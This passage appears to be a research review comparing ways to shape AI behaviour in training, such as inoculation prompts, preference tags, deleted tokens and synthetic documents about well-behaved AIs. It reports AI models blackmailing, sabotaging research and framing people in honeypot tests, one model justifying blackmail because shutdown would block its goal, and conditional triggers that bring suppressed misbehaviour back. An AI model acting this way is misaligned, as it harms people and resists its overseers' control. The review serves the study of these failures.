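| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
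| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing was the most misleading, because a model that looked almost harmless on the standard questions misbehaved in more than a fifth of its answers when the cues were present. Later training on ordinary chat left much less misbehaviour, about one bad answer in 240. The classroom result was weak in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

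With inoculation, the cues that triggered the behaviour included the original instruction, harmless instructions and even some with the opposite meaning. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with an inoculation instruction, some instructions to be honest or seek the truth led to misaligned answers. They had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. This matters to developers who plan to control a model by asking it to be honest.

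Inoculation sometimes strengthened the behaviour when a cue was present. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of the training data. Most inoculated models almost never did, but the rate was close to 100% when the inoculation instruction was put back in the prompt. A differently worded instruction suppressed the persona in every training run, and the persona returned only when the prompt was very similar to that instruction.

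Another experiment trained models on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction saying that the model gives obviously wrong answers. The test measured broad misalignment, not how often the models lied. With the instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time after training on another model's false answers, and about 12% after training on its own false answers.

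Training on answers generated with reasoning also seemed to help. Under the restored instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after training on answers generated without reasoning, 6.3% after training on answers from the reasoning model with the reasoning deleted, and 3.1% when the reasoning was included. Most of the improvement therefore came from something about the answers other than the written reasoning, possibly their format.

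Real training may leave less of the unwanted behaviour than these experiments did. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own answers and reason in writing. But the models were tested without the inoculation instruction, so the figure gives little evidence of how they would behave if the instruction were restored.

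The standard questions are also an imperfect measure of misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts substantially change the measured rate, and adding a cue makes a prompt longer. But the harmless instructions that triggered misalignment were only about a sentence long, and length alone can't explain why near-opposite instructions had such different effects in different models.

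### Would preference tags leak in the same way?

A tag makes behaviour conditional on purpose, so the remaining question is whether other text can trigger the same behaviour as the bad tag. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in two sizes of Qwen2.5, a prompt was more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if it put the model into an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did, although the evidence is a correlation. By the same reasoning, a prompt full of text that usually follows the bad tag might put a model into much the same state as the tag does. The list of email addresses may have had this effect in the personal-data experiment.

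Tags might still leak less than inoculation prompts. A document tagged sentence by sentence often has a good sentence directly after a bad one, so the model practises behaving well after bad text. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds similar practice to inoculation training by mixing in clean examples under many prompts, including some that resemble the inoculation instruction but reverse its meaning. Tagging whole documents would give the model much less of this practice.

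*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a tag. The researchers gave a 120-billion-parameter model a new token that stood for a special setting in which AIs may misbehave. They midtrained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AIs that gave harmful advice or deceived people in that setting and behaved well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the new token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

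The rate of risky advice was 21%, compared with 49% for a model without this preparation, and the rate of misalignment on other tests was 17% instead of 41%. Putting the same prompt in front of the risky advice didn't help without the midtraining, so the improvement came from the meaning the model had learned for the token. But ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further, and the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning also brought back some of the misbehaviour, even without the token.

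### Deleting the token

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) came close to testing the suggestion to delete the bad token. They added a new token to a model and trained only the numbers representing it, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without a bad trait. They then fine-tuned the model on bad examples with that token as the whole instruction, mixed in clean examples, and removed the token before testing.

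On reckless advice about extreme sports, this worked well. When someone typed an English description of the trait, Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, compared with 32% after inoculation with an English instruction. Other traits gave mixed results. These are the scores for the same model when someone typed the English instruction or a close variant:

| Trait | Before fine-tuning | No inoculation | English instruction | Deleted token |
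|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment after training on cheating | 12.0 | 30.4 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| Hard-coding answers to tests | 31.5 | 96.1 | 75.6 | 29.7 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 51 | 73.2 | 50.3 | 61.5 |
| Harassment | 59 | 60.2 | 25.4 | 50.0 |

The first three rows are percentages, and harassment is a score out of 100. The deleted token did worst on sycophancy and harassment, the two traits closest to the usual targets of preference tags. Even without the typed instruction, the model agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time, barely less than the 29.8% without inoculation.

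Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides a trait instead of deleting it. Given access to the models' parameters, an automated search for prompts brought back much of the reckless advice in Gemma and some in OLMo, but not in Qwen. When they skipped the step that gave the token its meaning, ordinary text that looked like the token could bring the trait back. Deleting a bad tag might therefore stop casual misuse of a model that people can reach only through a website, but it would be a weak safeguard for a model that anyone can download.

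They also compared the method with gradient routing, which directs what a model learns from flagged examples into separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. After training on cheating, gradient routing lowered Qwen's misalignment under the typed instruction to 0.1%. But on sports advice, it preserved less of the useful behaviour in the flagged examples for two of the three models.

### Recognition and disposition

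Defenders of training on bad text can reply that a model has to represent deception to recognise and avoid it. This has some support, since deleting toxic documents made one of NVIDIA's models worse at detecting offensive language. But recognising deception means estimating p(bad | x), the probability that a given text x is deceptive, whereas writing it under a tag means sampling from p(x | bad). Bayes' rule links the two, so a person with a language model and a good detector could generate many answers and keep only the deceptive ones. Being able to recognise deception therefore always makes deliberate misuse easier, but it doesn't make a model deceptive by default.

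Conditional training trains the model to write the bad segments, which is more than it needs to recognise them. A developer could instead put the tag after each segment and train the model to predict the tag, but not the words of the bad segments. The model would then learn to identify deceptive text without direct practice at producing it. However, it would learn less from the bad segments about facts and grammar, and keeping those lessons was one reason to prefer tagging to filtering.

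To find out what an existing model has kept, researchers would need tests on which recognition and disposition predict different results:

| Test | If the model only recognises deception | If it also keeps a disposition to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying lies in other people's text | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Ordinary questions | Honest | Honest |
| Writing a liar's lines for a novel | Succeeds | Succeeds |
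| Ordinary questions with cues from deceptive training text | Honest | Sometimes deceptive |
| Ordinary questions after a little unrelated training | Honest | Sometimes deceptive |

The first three tests can't show whether a tag has removed a behaviour or only made it conditional. The fourth, the kind Dubiński and colleagues ran, requires a developer to guess the right cues, but the last one doesn't. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) describe models that pass honesty tests yet lie after a single update on harmless data. They argue that certifying a model requires examining its parameters, the way it will be updated, or its behaviour after an update.

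If the tagged model lied in either test, it would still need to be compared with a control, because a model that had never seen the tagged text might also lie under the same conditions. The best control would be a model pretrained on the same corpus without the deceptive passages. If the tagged model recognised lies better than this control but lied no more often under cues or after further training, the defence would be much stronger.

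Researchers could also try to remove a model's disposition to deceive and see whether it can still recognise deception. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) starts with an inoculated model, restores the inoculation instruction, and trains the model to answer as it would without that instruction. The equivalent for tags would be to train a model to answer honestly under the bad tag, then test whether it can identify deception in other people's writing. To count the remaining lies, researchers would also have to establish what the model believed, for instance with neutral questions like those of Ren and colleagues.

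## Can documents that explain good conduct reach what tags miss?

Tags don't add new kinds of text to a corpus. If few passages show an AI accepting correction or admitting a mistake that nobody would have noticed, a model has little to learn these behaviours from, even if every tag is accurate. The alternative is to leave the corpus untagged and add documents that show an AI behaving well or explain why it should.

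Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages in which an AI faces shutdown, and the AI resists in 900 of them. Tagging gives the model 100 good examples, if the labeller can identify them. Adding 9,000 documents in which an AI accepts shutdown raises the share in which it accepts to 91%, without any tagging.

### Adding well-behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, which showed AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other. Each document also gave the reason for avoiding the alternative.

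The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action. For 2,671 of the questions, they had written thousands of documents about similar situations. For the other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, they had written none. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before chat training:

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
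| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The results in the right-hand column remove much of the reason to suspect that the documents had only taught the models how to pass the test. Some doubt remains because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so a model could have learned a general habit of picking whichever option sounds more like a responsible AI.

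Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Filtering left almost no text about AIs in such situations for the model to learn from, whereas the good documents often described an AI that considered the bad action and rejected it.

The benefit persisted after supervised chat training and DPO. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The documents also helped when they were added only in the last 1% of training, with a bad-action rate of 15.2% after chat training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell modestly, from 0.49 to 0.45 with documents throughout and to 0.47 with late ones.

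The experiment had limits beyond its two-option questions. The models were too weak to work as agents, and each condition had only one training run. The documents also presented good conduct together with the reasons for it, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons mattered.

### Selecting good conduct or explaining it

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic came closer to separating the two, working with agents. They used *honeypot evaluations*, which give a model a goal and an apparent chance to reach it by misconduct. The three tests offered opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, took these opportunities 22% of the time on average.

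Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on situations much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had resisted the temptation to misbehave. Although every example showed the right action, misconduct fell only to 15%. Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. The researchers think that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognizing good conduct in this setting.

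The researchers then changed the responses by giving the assistant an extra instruction while it generated its transcripts, for example to oppose deception and to argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts without misconduct. The assistant reasoned about ethics more often in these responses than in the earlier ones, where it had tended to pass over the chance to do so.

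| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypot transcripts selected by a judge | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot transcripts written under the best extra instruction | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In these conversations a user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. In one, a security specialist at a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant says that it shouldn't be the one to choose the number, then goes through what the specialist and their colleagues would need to consider. The assistant takes no actions in these examples, yet they improved its conduct as an agent. (The post says only that the advice matched the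 honeypot data. The 1% figure follows from its claims of a 28-fold saving in tokens and a 19-fold benefit from the final editing step.)

In that final step, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's *constitution*, a document about how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the subject of the conversations did little by itself. Rewriting can add reasoning that was missing from every draft, which a judge that only keeps or discards drafts can't do.

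These experiments used scores to select data, not as tags in the text, so they are only indirect evidence about tags. But filtering and tagging with the same labeller target the same distribution of text. If training on transcripts that passed the judge reduced misconduct only to 15%, a "good" tag with the same meaning might also have a limited effect. However, a model trained with tags would also train on the failed transcripts, and might learn from the contrast. A better preference model might also have chosen better transcripts.

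The results also don't prove that the explanations made the difference. The extra instructions could have changed the assistant's actions as well as its explanations, for instance by leading it to raise an objection with its managers. A cleaner test would be to delete the explanations from the same responses and train on what remained.

Training on near-copies of the test also generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on the synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the evaluation. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best overall on a broader automated assessment.

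### Teaching from a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model relies on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

To change those expectations, they trained base models on synthetic documents that discussed the constitution and on stories about AIs that acted on its principles, followed by a short stage of ordinary chat training. With a large set of documents and an emphasis on stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% above because it comes from a different model and measures only blackmail. In a related experiment, a corpus of more than 300 million tokens lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling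 as the corpus grew.

None of the stories targeted blackmail. They narrated a character's thinking to show why the character acted as it did. About 12,000 of them portrayed what the post calls good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in a hard conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content was responsible or whether any stories about kind AIs would have done as well.

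They also turned the documents into conversations in which the assistant gave the same information when a user asked about its values. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. One explanation they offer is that pretraining has already taught models to learn facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims might teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

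### Can a model recite a principle without acting on it?

A model might memorise a constitution without acting on it. Against this, Kutasov and colleagues report that models with better recall also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. This correlation is encouraging, but a larger corpus could improve recall and conduct separately. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and that this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

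Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a trading world in which a model picks one of five ships for a voyage. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. To find out which motive a model had acquired, they tested it on choices where the two conflicted.

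The documents worked well until the fine-tuning data contained a few examples that favoured the other motive. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model of roughly 110 billion parameters, after 190 million tokens of midtraining:

| Fine-tuning examples | Charter model follows the charter | Profit model maximises profit |
|---|---|---|
| All fit both motives | 90% | 92% |
| 2% favour the other motive | 13% | 46% |

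When asked about the charter in conversation, the models in the middle column gave about equally accurate and supportive answers, so those answers would not have revealed that one of the models had largely stopped following it.

Those 164 examples made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data, but they were the only ones that could distinguish the motives. Following the charter explained the other 98%, while maximising profit explained all of it, so a model that learns from evidence would be expected to switch to maximising profit. The result is still a warning, because real training data probably contains similar examples. If overseers sometimes reward an agent for hiding an error, those rewards could outweigh a large number of documents about candour.

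Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. They credit *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), an earlier paper on midtraining from a written specification, with first showing that this is possible. In their own test, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

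Many of those documents contained demonstrations of the two missing rules. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations with an equal amount of description, the gains shrank in both models. Explanations still helped, but they helped more alongside examples. This matters especially for corrigibility, because developers would like to describe good conduct in situations they can't yet demonstrate.

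The setting is artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that companies may use better methods. Anthropic's agents faced moral choices that appear throughout human writing, whereas the charter's rules existed nowhere else. A model may generalize a familiar value more easily than an invented trading rule.

### Does the effect survive later training?

Most assistants go through a great deal of further training after any training on documents. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gains from documents lasted by running reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had already trained on constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage throughout.

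This reinforcement learning used only environments that reward harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Training that rewards completing tasks would be a harder test. In one blackmail transcript, the model's stated justification was that shutdown would prevent it from pursuing its assigned goal of serving American interests. Rewarding an agent for reaching its goals might strengthen that reasoning.

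Anthropic has used these methods in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5's rate of misconduct on the original tests was zero. But the company changed other parts of its training at the same time, so the result can't be attributed to the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

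Baines and colleagues found a weaker effect under reinforcement learning, even though the rewards didn't favour either motive. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same ambiguous task, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. After supervised fine-tuning, midtraining on the charter raised compliance by 34 percentage points. After GRPO without written reasoning, it raised compliance by only 8 points, and the models mostly chose profit. With written reasoning, the charter model started with a moderate advantage and lost a little of it. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word while narrowing down its options, but then chose the most profitable ship.

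Even harmless-looking chat training can wear away what documents teach. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, picked concern for animals as their target because ordinary safety training pays it little attention. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents, or on a similar number of questions and answers, and scored the models on 26 questions about animal welfare:

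| Unrelated chat examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Documents look far better in the first row, but the models learned from 27 times as many tokens of documents (5.12 million) as of answers (0.19 million). The same Gemini model also wrote the documents and graded the results. In a separate comparison, documents by Gemini led to higher scores than documents by Grok or Claude. Brazilek and Tidmarsh attribute this to better data, but the grader may have been biased toward its own style.

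The advantage had disappeared by the last row. This conflicts with the results of Tice and colleagues, whose models kept most of their improvement through more than two million chat examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they added documents to a model that had already learned to chat, while Tice and colleagues added them to base models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used much less text, about five million tokens compared with at least 500 million.

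Training on the animal documents also raised the model's scores for compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and this gain remained after unrelated chat training. Documents that linked compassion to being an AI assistant worked better than documents that didn't mention AI, which fits the view that a model has to connect a value with the character it plays.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective, but using them would be awkward for a developer aiming for honesty. One of their templates attributed the claim that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for non-human beings to recent research at Berkeley. Anthropic's document writers, by contrast, had instructions not to invent facts about the constitution or the wider world.

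### Labels and explanations on the same target

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no experiment that compared tags with explanatory documents in otherwise identical models. Several come close, but all concern harmful content or broad values, not honesty or corrigibility in particular.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. Maini and colleagues, for example, added their warning token to rewritten text and moral education. Sam and colleagues also trained versions of their models with the rewritten text and refusals but no warning token. Introducing the package earlier made safe and unsafe text only slightly easier to tell apart using these models' internal activations, while the improvement was larger with the token. A label may therefore be particularly useful for teaching a model to recognise something, regardless of what the documents teach it about how to act.

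The closest thing to a direct comparison is in *Beyond Safe Data* by Li, Tang and colleagues (2026). They insert a label after each segment of text that marks it as safe or unsafe and names the type of harm. The model learns to produce these labels as it writes, and to stop when it labels its own text unsafe. To compare this with other methods, they built a fictional medical world in which drugs cause good or bad outcomes. Describing a drug's side effects counts as safe, but telling someone which drug would cause a particular injury counts as harmful.

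They trained small models on this world and attacked them in two ways. One attack started the model's answer for it, and the other fine-tuned the model on harmless data first. These are the rates at which the attacks succeeded:

| Treatment of the harmful passages | Answer started by the attacker | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
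| Deleted, with safety labels throughout the rest | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Deletion failed because a model that knows what each drug does can work backwards to the drug that causes a given injury. Removing every mention of a bad outcome prevented this, but accuracy on safe questions was then only 53.9%, compared with 75.0% for the labelled model.

Labels clearly beat rewriting here, but the rewriting explained little. A template restated each harmful passage and called the outcome dangerous, with none of the reasoning in Anthropic's advice data. The labels also gave the model a way to interrupt itself, which the rewritten text could not do. Labels suited the target too, since dangerous instructions, unlike a well-told lie, can be recognized from the passage itself.

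The protection also depended on who controlled the model. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues mixed a few of their own examples into an attacker's fine-tuning data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a safety label. These measures reduced the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful data from 79.5% to 7%.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used a safety score to help choose which documents would receive written explanations. They ran the safety classifier of Maini and colleagues over a corpus of 500 billion tokens and selected every document it rated harmful, along with an equal amount of harmless text. Another model then inserted a first-person comment into each document, averaging 53 tokens, that judged the preceding text against a constitution. A token before each comment marked it as the assistant's.

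They trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted. Including the comments throughout pretraining lowered the rate of risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Adding the same comments only in midtraining barely helped with the dilemmas, although it was enough to make the model resist harmful requests. Starting early helped much more here than it did in Tice and colleagues' work, and the reason for the difference is unclear. With a smaller model and less text, the gap between adding comments early and adding them late was only about 4 points.

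The wording of the comments mattered too. In smaller-scale tests with questions about the constitution, training with third-person comments or plain summaries gave scores close to those from ordinary training. Commenting only on harmful documents, or only on harmless ones, also worked less well. So the gain didn't come simply from adding text at the places the classifier had picked.

Minder and colleagues also compared these smaller models with Maini and colleagues' tagged model. The tagged model resisted attacks better but refused 33.2% of harmless requests, roughly twice as many as the models with comments. After the same chat training as the others, its refusals fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. It also had the lowest score on questions about the constitution, which it had never been trained to follow. Because it was trained on ten times as much text and a different set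 of safety data, the comparison can't show whether tags or comments are better.

The comments had effects that chat training alone could not explain. When the researchers removed every chat example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model still cited that article about a fifth as often as before, while an ordinary model never did. But the improvement on dilemmas appeared only if the chat training used responses in the same style as the comments. Later training on chemistry weakened the improvement, though the models with early comments still did better. Whether it would survive reinforcement learning is untested.

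A fair comparison would choose one target behavior, such as an agent reporting its own errors, and train four models on the same corpus: one with tags, one with explanatory documents, one with both and one with neither. A fifth could train on the same documents with the reasons removed. The tests would need to include tasks in which hiding an error would be advantageous, and to be run before and after reinforcement learning that rewards finishing the task.

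Training a model on both tags and synthetic documents might have an advantage that neither method has alone. Whoever commissions a synthetic document can specify what the AI in it believes, so a tag for honesty on that document could be accurate by design. The rest of the corpus could stay untagged, as most of NVIDIA's samples did. But the model might learn to associate the tag with synthetic text instead of honesty. To prevent this, developers would have to write dishonest examples in the same style and give them the opposite tag, which would also teach the model to produce dishonest text.
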